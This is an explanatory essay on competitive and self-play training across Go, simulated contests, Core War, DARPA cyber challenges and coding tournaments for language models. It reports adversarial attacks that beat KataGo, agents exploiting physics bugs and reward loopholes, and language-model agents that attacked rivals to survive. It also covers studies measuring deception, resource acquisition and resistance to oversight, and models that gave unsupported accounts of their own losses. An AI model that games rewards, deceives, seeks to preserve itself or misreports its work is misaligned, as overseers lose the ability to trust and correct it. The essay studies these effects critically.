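KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly by self-play, with methods similar to AlphaZero's, and it is much stronger than any human professional. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat it, and they published the results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker learned from repeated games against it. The attacker could also use KataGo's network during its own search to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won about 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat professionals.

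An early version of the attack tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Go players reasonably objected that this wasn't a real win. The later attack works under any normal rules. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and then loses the whole ring at once.

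People can learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs.

The attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. This is another cycle that Elo ratings can't represent. KataGo's rating correctly predicts its results against opponents who play normal Go, but it would also have predicted a certain win against Pelrine.

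Self-play probably missed the fault because both sides had it. A program that wrongly rates such rings as safe won't attack them, so its copy never loses that way and the error is never corrected. A person who understands why stones live or die can apply the idea to an unusual shape, and even a mediocre player would usually notice the danger. KataGo's judgments were extremely accurate for the positions that came up in its training, but it lacked a general understanding of when a group is safe. Its rating couldn't reflect this weakness as long as no opponent looked for it.

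In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences, each time by training a new attacker against the improved program:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training | 91% |
| The researchers trained attackers and defender in turn for several rounds | 81% |
| The researchers used a different type of neural network, trained from scratch | 78% |

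The first two defences worked against attacks the defender had already seen, but not against new ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to recognise particular examples but not the general principle. The third result suggests that the weakness comes more from self-play than from one kind of network, although testing a single alternative design can't prove it.

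These results are also a warning about leagues like AlphaStar's. Exploiters make a program harder to beat, but Go has simple rules and a clear result, and the researchers knew exactly which weakness they wanted to remove. Removing weaknesses should be harder in a game where nobody knows what they are.

### Language models that train on games

Language models can improve at reasoning through trial and error on problems with known answers, but people have to collect those problems. Developers began using self-play to avoid this work. In a game, the rules determine who won, and the opponent gets harder to beat as the model improves.

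In *SPIRAL* (2025), Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues trained small language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. The same model played both sides. Because the first player often has an advantage, the researchers compared each result with the average for that side of the game, so that the model got no credit for playing the easier side.

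They then gave the models tests unrelated to the games. A 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, trained only on Kuhn poker, improved by 8.6% on mathematics and 8.4% on general reasoning. The same model gained less when it was trained to imitate 25,000 games by an expert player. The researchers suggest that the model learned habits from poker that also help with mathematics, such as working through possible cases one at a time.

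*R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang, Wenhao Yu and colleagues, set up a contest between two copies of a model, in which one writes mathematics problems and the other answers them. The first copy gets its highest reward when about half of the second copy's attempts at a problem give the same answer. This applies the argument for evenly matched opponents to the difficulty of problems. A Qwen model trained this way gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 7.5 on general reasoning.

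R-Zero has no rules to decide which answer is right, so it treats the most common answer as the correct one. As the questions got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. A longer contest of this kind could train the model on its own mistakes. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, avoids the problem by having the model set programming tasks, since a computer can run the code and check the answer.

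The gains outside the games may come from training that brings out skills the model already had. This seems to have happened in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when the rewards were for correct answers. Models from other families, such as Meta's Llama, gained little or nothing from random rewards. A later version of the SPIRAL study reports improvements in Llama models too, which makes this explanation less likely to account for all the gains. Training the same model on the same poker games but deciding the winner at random would test the explanation more directly.

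Gains also depend on the model's starting point. A model that hasn't yet learned to follow a test's format can gain many points just by learning to write its answer in the right place. SPIRAL's gain was only about 2% in a model that already had extensive training in reasoning, which is closer to the models people use.

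## Hide-and-seek and other simulated contests with unplanned results

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, made simulated creatures fight over a cube. Each creature had a body of jointed blocks and a small control network that worked its muscles, and both could change from one generation to the next. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight seconds to get control of it. The best fifth of the population survived, and altered or combined copies of the survivors replaced the rest.

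The score depended mainly on how far each creature was from the cube at the end:

score = 1 + (opponent's distance − own distance) / (opponent's distance + own distance)

A creature that finished 1 unit away, with its opponent 3 units away, scored 1.5. Either halving its own distance or doubling its opponent's would have raised the score to about 1.71, so a creature could gain as much by keeping its opponent away as by getting closer itself.

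Some creatures evolved to push their opponents away from the cube, one pinned a smaller opponent down, and others covered the cube so that their opponents couldn't reach it. The overall winner batted the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. In some runs the lead changed many times between two competing species. Most creatures moved the same way whatever their opponent did, so they adapted almost entirely between generations rather than during a contest.

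Sims's creatures also evolved unintended ways to score well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how creatures he bred for speed on land grew tall and stiff and simply fell over. Some swimmers reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, which exploited calculation errors in the simulated physics. In the cube contest, Sims made tall creatures start further back so they couldn't win by falling onto the cube.

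In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) kept the bodies fixed and trained only the control networks, by trial and error. In their sumo game, two simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants" tried to knock each other down or push each other out of a ring. The winner got a reward of +1000 and the loser −1000, and in a draw both got −1000. A humanoid that moves at random can't stand, so for roughly the first 10–15% of training the agents also got a reward for staying upright and near the centre.

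In simulated sumo, the humanoids learned a stable fighting stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another run, one agent charged and the other stepped aside at the edge of the ring. In a penalty shoot-out, the kicker moved quickly left and right in front of the ball, which looked like a feint. The researchers had rewarded none of these moves directly. Sumo agents that kept the early reward throughout training learned only to stand and move to the centre, and they lost clearly to agents that trained mostly on the result.

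Bansal and colleagues exposed a sumo agent to simulated wind, which it had never encountered before. In the weakest wind it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of 500, compared with 179 for an agent trained alone to walk. In the strongest wind the averages were 123 and 95. The comparison slightly favours sumo training, because only the sumo agent had practised staying upright while being pushed.

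### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which came from OpenAI. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

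After that, each hider got +1 at every step if the seekers could see none of the hiders, and −1 if they could see any. The seekers got the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for going too far outside the arena, but nothing in the reward mentioned boxes or ramps. The agents learned by self-play and went through six strategies:

| Strategy | Team | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
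| Building a fort from boxes and walls | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using a ramp to get over the wall | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | About 110 million |
| "Surfing" to the fort on top of a box | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking the boxes as well | Hiders | About 458 million |

The last number comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The other numbers are approximate too, because Baker and colleagues elsewhere give 132 million games for the locked ramps.

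About 270 million games after the hiders learned to lock the ramps, the seekers began dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp and stepping onto the box. The researchers had not expected any further strategies. The simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker that held on to the box beneath it could ride it to the fort and jump in. The hiders responded by trying to lock every box, with only partial success. Teams of one or two often didn't have time, and the hiders' reward kept falling.

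Box surfing resulted from a design choice that nobody had thought through. The agents also exploited errors in the physics simulation, and some hiders ran out of the arena, shielding themselves with boxes. OpenAI remarks that agents often find unintended ways to exploit the environment or the physics.

Competition alone didn't guarantee the later strategies. With one hider, one seeker, no walls and a fixed starting position, only two stages appeared. And when the researchers updated the network on much smaller batches of experience, the agents never learned to lock the ramps.

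Still, the opponents gave the exploration some direction. The researchers trained other agents with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely been in. These agents moved objects around without obvious purpose, and they moved boxes much less when the reward took every detail of the situation into account.

### What the agents could do elsewhere

Baker and colleagues gave the agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and some further training on each. They compared them with agents that started from scratch and with the agents trained to explore:

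| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Find the order in which four boxes must be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have disappeared behind a wall | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents from scratch, but slower to learn |

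The last result is the most surprising, because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. They could build them to hide but couldn't readily reuse the skill for anything else. Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones on the box-handling tasks. Memory did improve with training, and agents from the last stage were 20% better than those from the first at locking a box and returning. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient".

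Competition gave better transfer in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025), which trained simulated drones with a reward for winning races against each other. The drones learned to overtake and block, and their skills carried over to real drones more reliably than those of drones trained alone with a reward for progress along the course. But this transfer may be easier than the kind the cylinder test measured, because the drones had to do the same task in a new environment rather than a new task in the same environment.

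### Reward, behaviour and goal

In 1997 students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry was a neural network, trained by simulated evolution, that could choose squares extremely far away. Lehman and colleagues recount that it won many games by immediately playing one of these squares. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the game.

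The networks were rewarded for winning, and evolution kept those that opened with a distant move because they won more often. Crashing the opponent was a goal only in an observer's description, since a network's only input was the board and it had no information about anyone's memory.

An observer can record an agent's reward and behaviour, but attributing a goal to the agent means predicting what it would do in other circumstances. Suppose the opponents had stored only the occupied squares, so that a distant move wasted a turn. If the network still made that move, it would have learned a fixed habit, but if it started building rows of five, the description "trying to win" would fit it much better.

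The same problem comes up in hide-and-seek, where hiders that lock the ramps may be trying to stay hidden, to keep ramps away from seekers, or to have everything locked by the end of the preparation phase. All three goals lead to much the same moves in training.

Goal misgeneralisation happens when designers reward the right thing, but the agent learns a different goal that earns the same reward during training. In a new setting, the agent stays competent but pursues that goal instead of the intended one. The noughts-and-crosses case is different because its rules awarded a win for a crash.

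*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent could do equally well by learning to get the coin or to run to the end. To tell these two goals apart, the researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but often missed the coin and ran to the end.

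The agents still collected many coins because the coins were on their way. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, a score of 59% would look like partial success.

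More varied training largely fixes the fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level. That is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which two goals to separate. To do the same for hiders that lock ramps, someone would first have to think of the different goals the hiders might have learned.

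### Does competition make agents aggressive?

People may have evolved to be vengeful, aggressive and spiteful because those traits helped them compete. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that competitive training could select for the same traits in AI systems, for example if developers keep the systems that do best relative to others. It calls this plausible but doesn't claim that anyone has shown it.

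The simulated contests produced plenty of behaviour that looks aggressive. The clearest case is a variant of hide-and-seek in which seekers scored points by collecting food and hiders lost the same number. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers couldn't move, two hiders pushed them into a corner and a third followed at a distance, ready to bring a box. The hiders then walled the seekers in with boxes.

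All of these behaviors earned points. Trapping two seekers takes far less building than fencing off food scattered over much of the arena. In sumo, knocking the opponent down is the task, and Sims's formula rewarded creatures for keeping their opponents away. The experiments show that agents will learn to attack or confine others when the rules reward it, even if the designers didn't foresee it, but can't show whether agents would do so without a reward.

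Locking up every ramp and box also looks like power-seeking, which means acquiring resources or control because they help with almost any goal. In another variant, though, the hiders didn't take whatever they could. They could earn extra points by eating food while hidden, and they learned to build a fort around the area where it appeared. When the researchers enlarged that area, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

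Some researchers expect capable agents to seek power even without competition, because resources and self-preservation are useful for so many goals. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its leading defences, including the mathematical ones, don't establish a version strong enough to support warnings of catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a qualified version, which is more likely to predict what agents do if they have a chance at nearly absolute power. Because the idea also applies to agents without rivals, an experiment on competition has to include agents trained without opponents for comparison.

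To test whether competition leaves a tendency that outlasts its reward, researchers could take the hiders that learned to trap seekers, stop their learning and put them in a new game with the same boxes. The reward would depend on moving boxes to marked places, and the other agents would be harmless. If the former hiders still trapped the other agents, and agents trained without opponents didn't, the tendency would have come from competition. The researchers could then replace the boxes with other objects to see whether the agents had learned a general aim or only a sequence of movements.

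The agents would also have to be competent in the new game, which competitive training doesn't guarantee. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes two agents that trained against each other in a game about claiming territory. After 8,000 games, one of them beat a randomly moving opponent 73.5% of the time, but after 12,000 games it won only 21.6% of the time. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, so the decline didn't show up in the training results. An agent like this might leave others alone in a new setting only because it can't play competently there.

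### Language models in a world with too little energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulated world where every step uses energy and an agent that runs out dies. The prompt described the world and the possible actions but included no instruction to survive. In one experiment, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and no other energy was available. An agent could share its energy or attack, which killed the other agent and took its energy.

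| Model | Attacked | Attacked when the prompt called it a game | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

The last column is for the ordinary prompt. Two smaller OpenAI models never attacked either.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute such behaviour to survival habits that the models picked up from their training text, and say that aggression appeared only in larger models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. The samples were also tiny, probably six trials for each model and prompt, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. Even GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one could be chance. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large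 would still come up about 8% of the time.

The models had not learned from winning or losing in this world, so the experiment shows little about what models learn from competition. The same is true of *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), in which language models boasted more and became more aggressive in debates when the prompt put them under competitive pressure. Without that wording, they boasted only a little. Training can have such effects too. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), models trained to compete for customers became more dishonest, though the dishonesty could itself help them win customers.

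Any study of competitive training would also have to separate the effect of competition from that of reward training in general. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) trained the open language model OLMo-3 without opponents, using rewards for answers that a computer can check. They measured how often it showed behaviour such as deception, resource acquisition or resistance to oversight. The rate rose from 25.0% to 46.1% by about step 200, then fell to 11.8% by the end of training. Whether reward training appears to increase or reduce such behaviour therefore depends on when the model is tested.

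## Programs that fight programs: Core War, the Cyber Grand Challenge and CodeClash

The Canadian computer scientist A. K. Dewdney presented Core War in *Scientific American* in 1984. Each player writes a short program, called a warrior, in a simple language called Redcode. A simulator loads two warriors at random places in one circular memory, the core, and runs one instruction from each in turn. The core typically has 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, *Digital Red Queen*, 2026). A warrior loses when it runs an instruction that stops it, usually one that its opponent has written into the core.

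A warrior can read, copy and overwrite any cell, including its own. It can also start extra processes, which share its turns. A process stops if it tries to execute a DAT instruction, which only stores data, and a warrior loses when its last process stops. If both warriors are still running after a set number of turns, the game is a draw.

Dewdney's own example, Dwarf, fits into four cells:

| Cell | Instruction | What it does |
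|---|---|---|
| 0 | ADD #4, 3 | Adds 4 to the second number in cell 3 |
| 1 | MOV 2, @2 | Copies cell 3 to the cell that this number points to |
| 2 | JMP −2 | Goes back to cell 0 |
| 3 | DAT #0, #0 | The "bomb" |

Redcode counts addresses from the instruction that contains them, so the 3 in cell 0 and the 2 in cell 1 both refer to cell 3. After the first addition, cell 3 holds 4, so Dwarf copies the bomb four cells past it, to cell 7. The next bombs land in cells 11 and 15, and so on around the core.

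Dwarf needs 2,000 bombs, or 6,000 of its turns, to get back to where it started. Any warrior with four instructions in a row will have been hit by then. Dwarf survives because 8,000 is divisible by 4, so the last bomb lands on cell 3, which already holds a bomb. In a core of 8,001 cells, that bomb would land on Dwarf's own jump instruction and stop it.

Players sort most warriors into three types, named after the children's game:

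- Stones are bombers like Dwarf, which scatter bombs without looking for the enemy.
- Papers copy themselves to new places as fast as they can.
- Scissors search the core for other code and attack where they find it.

Paper usually beats stone because it makes copies faster than stone's bombs destroy them. Scissors usually beats paper because copies all over the core are easy to find. Stone usually beats scissors because a searching program tends to be longer and slower than a bomber, and it wastes turns attacking old bombs that it mistakes for the enemy.

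Since the 1990s, players have sent their warriors to online servers called hills. A new warrior plays every warrior already on the hill, and the one with the lowest score drops off. Scissors do well on a hill full of papers, so a warrior can rise or fall as its opponents change, even if its own code stays the same. Players study the results and write better warriors.

### Evolving warriors with a language model

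Kumar's team, from MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI, used a language model to do the rewriting. They started with one warrior and evolved a second to beat it, then a third to beat both, and so on. The older warriors never changed. The method is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

Each round is a long search in which the system repeatedly picks a stored warrior at random, the language model rewrites it, and the simulator tests the new version against all previous champions. The system sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much of the core they cover, and keeps the best of each kind. This preserves unusual warriors that aren't strong yet but may lead to strong ones. The language model gets a short Redcode manual and a request to improve the warrior, but it doesn't see the battle results. It is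 useful mainly because random changes to Redcode mostly produce programs that don't work.

The researchers tested the evolved warriors against 294 warriors written by people. A single round produced specialists, each evolved against one opponent. A single specialist beat only about 28% of the human warriors, but for 283 of the 294, at least one specialist managed a win or a draw. With more rounds, the new warriors did increasingly well against human warriors that had played no part in their evolution.

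Although the runs began with different warriors, warriors from separate runs also grew more alike in behaviour, but not in source code. Sakana AI's summary of the experiment, *Digital Red Queen*, compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

The runs had more in common than birds and bats do, because in every run the language model worked from the same manual and instructions, and the search sorted warriors by the same two measures. The task also changes less with each round, since the latest champion is half of the opposition in round 2 but only a twentieth of it in round 20. Using a different language model in each run would show how much of the similarity comes from Core War and how much from the model that writes the warriors.

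### Seven machines in Las Vegas

Core War takes place in a simulated computer that exists only for the game. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest involving the kinds of flaws that let attackers into real software. DARPA wrote the software for the contest and ran it on a simplified operating system with no connection to outside networks. Some programs contained copies of famous flaws, such as Heartbleed.

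The Cyber Grand Challenge final took place before an audience in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven systems received the same programs, and each had to look for flaws, repair its own copies and prove that it could break into its rivals' copies, all without help from its builders.

| System | Team | Points | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | $2 million |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | $1 million |
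| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | $750,000 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | – |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | – |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | – |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | – |

For each program in each round, the score was proportional to

availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the program stopped working or got slower. Security was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the system broke into. A system that did nothing and was never broken into scored 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. Breaking into three rivals would have raised its score to 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.

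Installing a repair took the program offline for a round. A system that repaired a program nobody could break into therefore lost 2 points and gained nothing. Repairing a program already under successful attack lost it 1 point, which it regained in the next round. A good system had to find flaws and also judge which were worth fixing, much as a company does when a repair means shutting down a service.

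These rules also kept the scores close. Systems earned most of their points by leaving working programs alone, so Mayhem beat the last-placed system by only about 14%. Mayhem stopped working properly for part of the final but still won, because it had built up a lead and its programs kept earning points in the meantime. The ranking partly reflects skill at finding flaws, but it also depends heavily on restraint and luck.

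Mayhem then entered the human hacking contest at DEF CON, a security conference held in Las Vegas the same week, and came last. ForAllSecure turned Mayhem into a software-testing product, and in 2020 the company won a Pentagon contract worth up to $45 million. The security company Bugcrowd bought the company in 2025. The original machine went on display at the Smithsonian.

### From semifinal to final in the AI Cyber Challenge

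DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. Entrants could use language models from several companies. They worked separately on the same code and no longer attacked each other, so the event was closer to a fixed test with prizes than to a head-to-head contest.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
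|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that at least one team found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws that at least one team repaired | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first announced 77% and 61% for the final and later revised the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million. The average task cost about $152.

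This is a large gain for one year, especially since the final had seven teams and the semifinal about 40. But the flaws were different, the teams had much bigger computing budgets in the final, and the language models they used had improved. Running the semifinal systems on the final's software would have shown how much the teams' own work contributed, but nobody did this.

The contest probably sped up development. It paid teams to work on one problem for two years, and the finalists had to publish their systems as open source. The 18 real flaws are the best evidence that these systems were useful outside the contest.

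### Halite and its programmers

Other contests exist mainly for the people who write the entries. In 2016 Michael Truell and Ben Spector created Halite during an internship at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm. Each player writes a program that controls pieces on a grid. Pieces gain strength by staying still and can take new territory by moving, and opposing pieces weaken each other when they meet. The program with the most territory at the end wins.

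A beginner could download a simple working program, change a few lines and upload it. The server then matched it against others, and its author could watch the replays, see where it wasted its pieces and try again the same evening. Players explained their strategies in a public forum, so a good idea spread quickly and stopped being an advantage. About 1,500 people took part in the first season and nearly 6,000 in the second.

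Two Sigma got the attention of thousands of programmers it might want to hire. Truell later co-founded the company behind Cursor, a popular program for writing code with language models, but he had built Halite, so his success isn't evidence that playing it teaches programming. Strong programmers are also more likely to enter such contests. Without comparing entrants with similar people who didn't enter, it is hard to tell how much Halite improved their skills.

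### CodeClash: language models as the programmers

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) has language models compete through programs, as Halite's players do. Two models each get a working program for one of six games, or "arenas": Halite, Core War, poker, a snake game, a tank battle and RobotRumble, in which teams of robots fight on a grid. A tournament has 15 rounds. In each round, a model has up to 30 steps to read files, run tests and edit its program, and then the two programs play each other, usually 1,000 times. The model whose program wins more often wins the round.

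A model remembers nothing from earlier rounds except what it has written into its files. It gets detailed records of the games, but it can't normally see its opponent's code. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments, and the researchers fitted Elo ratings to the results:

| Model | Overall | Core War | Halite | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1408 | 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1522 | 1599 |
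| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1576 | 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1111 | 1233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 926 | 1185 | 1429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 1186 | 978 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1170 | 824 | 886 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 784 | 945 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 overall, but by so little that it would be expected to take only 54% of the points in a match between them. The average also hides large differences between games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall but fourth in poker, and it led GPT-5 by 442 rating points in Core War.

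The researchers then matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 with gigachad, the best open-source program on RobotRumble's public leaderboard. Claude could revise its program after every round, while gigachad stayed the same. Claude lost all 150 rounds and won none of the 37,500 games. The paper's summary says that top models lose every round to expert human programmers, but that claim is too broad because the test covered only one model against one program in one game.

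The models rarely investigated their losses properly. GPT-5 judged the records of what the models had done, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers about 90% of the time. Every model except the two Claude models made unsupported changes in more than 65% of rounds, meaning that nothing it had read or tested justified them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only about one in five. In the snake game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported reason for a defeat in 46% of rounds, sometimes after reading only the first lines of a game record.

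Yang and colleagues also argue that models can't recover from setbacks. Their evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Some of that drop would appear even if losing a round had no effect on the next one. A model that won 95% of rounds against half its opponents and 47% against the other half would win 71% overall but only 51% after a loss, because most of its losses would come against the stronger half. Comparing rounds against the same opponent in the same game would be a fairer test.

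The code got messier with every round. Human programmers usually create most of their files early and then improve them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept adding files steadily, more than 30 per tournament, and never used 18 of them after the round in which it made them. One of its projects ended with 52 files, including 13 with names starting with "analyze_" that mostly did the same thing. By contrast, o3 created fewer than five files per tournament and came third overall.

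CodeClash found no link between how a model edited its code and how often it won. That isn't surprising, because the contest counts only wins and ends after 15 rounds, too soon to show how much money cluttered code costs a company when someone has to change the program years later.

### Student programs at Tsinghua

Students at Tsinghua University in Beijing run an annual contest with a new game each year and have kept the old entries. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 of these games and 1,920 archived programs to test newer language models. Some students entered several versions, so the programs came from fewer than 1,920 competitors.

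A model gets the rules, the leaderboard and the code of the program in 40th place. It can play 128 test matches against opponents of its choice and watch the replays. Up to 16 times, it can also have its program rated against all the archived ones. The best of these ratings counts, and a run ends early if the program reaches first place. The researchers ran each test three times and reported the median:

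| Model | First places in 12 games | Text processed (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 6 | 737 |
| GPT6-sol | 4 | 260 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 | 901 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 3 | 1,454 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 550 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 866 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1 | 424 |

A token is a word or part of a word. Opus 5.5 also used a different harness from the other models, so the comparison isn't purely between models.

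Every model topped the ladder in a maze game called Rollman, but no model did so in half of the 12 games, where the best placings ranged from second to fifteenth. Games with longer rules were generally harder for the models, though length can't be the whole explanation, because the rules of Go are shorter than those of any of the 12.

First place here means the highest rating, which doesn't require beating the top student program in a direct match. The model could also keep adjusting to the student programs, which stayed fixed. Even so, the result is very different from Claude's 150 defeats a year earlier. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from better models, because RobotRumble wasn't among the games and the Tsinghua models had more ways to learn about their opponents.

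GLM-5.3 revised its program well in Dorado, a game in which players mine gold and use it to recruit and strengthen heroes. The program started in 41st place and rose to 14th after the model fixed how it assigned miners and made it track when mines were open. The model then had the program spend its upgrades on two heroes while protecting its mining income, and the program reached third. Other changes dropped it back below 40th, and each time the model restored its best version.

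More practice didn't always help. The researchers tripled GLM-5.3's budget in four games where it had not reached first place. Its best program stayed the same in two, but rose from 26th to 19th in Miracle, a strategy game, and from ninth to sixth in a tower-defence game.

The researchers conclude that detailed replays help more than bare results, and that a model can get past a plateau by studying other programs' games. Both ideas are plausible, but the runs vary too much to prove them. In the tower-defence game AntWar, GLM-5.3 was 238 points better with replays than without, yet two AntWar experiments with replays and apparently identical settings differ by 346 points. In Miracle, the model came 15th after studying other programs' games and 26th in the main experiment, where it studied its own. But it also came 15th in another test that used only its own games.

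The winning programs were mostly simple. Hand-written rules and weighted scores made up 79% of the decision code on average, and look-ahead search made up more than a tenth of it in only 7 of 84 programs. Fast search won the chess tournaments of the 1970s, so the models may have missed an obvious way to improve their programs, although some of these games have too many possible moves for deep search.

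### What the contestants kept

Like Elo ratings, CodeClash's win rates are relative, so they can't show whether the programs got better in absolute terms. Playing each model's program from round 15 against its own program from round 1 would be an easy way to check. The Tsinghua study and the Core War experiment give clearer evidence of progress, since they measured new programs against human-written ones that didn't change.

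The language model itself learned nothing in any of these three experiments. Its notes and code improved, but its weights stayed fixed, so it would start a new game from the same place as before. A student who loses at Halite for a month, by contrast, can take what she learned to the next contest. The Core War experiment produced better warriors without improving the model that wrote them. According to The Decoder, Sakana AI nonetheless presents it, among other projects, as evidence that AI systems can already improve themselves in controlled research.

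CodeClash suggests using its tournaments to train models through self-play, much as AlphaStar's league trained its players. The models would learn from winning and losing, and the scoring would matter more than it does now. CodeClash doesn't penalize a model for leaving dozens of useless files behind, so training on the results wouldn't discourage this.

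## Chatbots judged by the public: the Loebner Prize and Chatbot Arena

Conversation has no rules that determine a winner, as Core War and Halite do, so a contest between chatbots needs people to judge it. Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, launched the first well-known contest of this kind in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts. It followed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and then decides which is which. The most human-like program each year won a small prize, originally $2,000. Loebner also offered $25,000 for the first program that judges couldn't tell from a person and $100,000 for one that could also handle pictures and sound, but nobody ever won either of these prizes.

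Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called the Loebner Prize a publicity stunt that didn't help the field. In 1995 he jokingly offered a prize to anyone who could stop the contest, and Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor.

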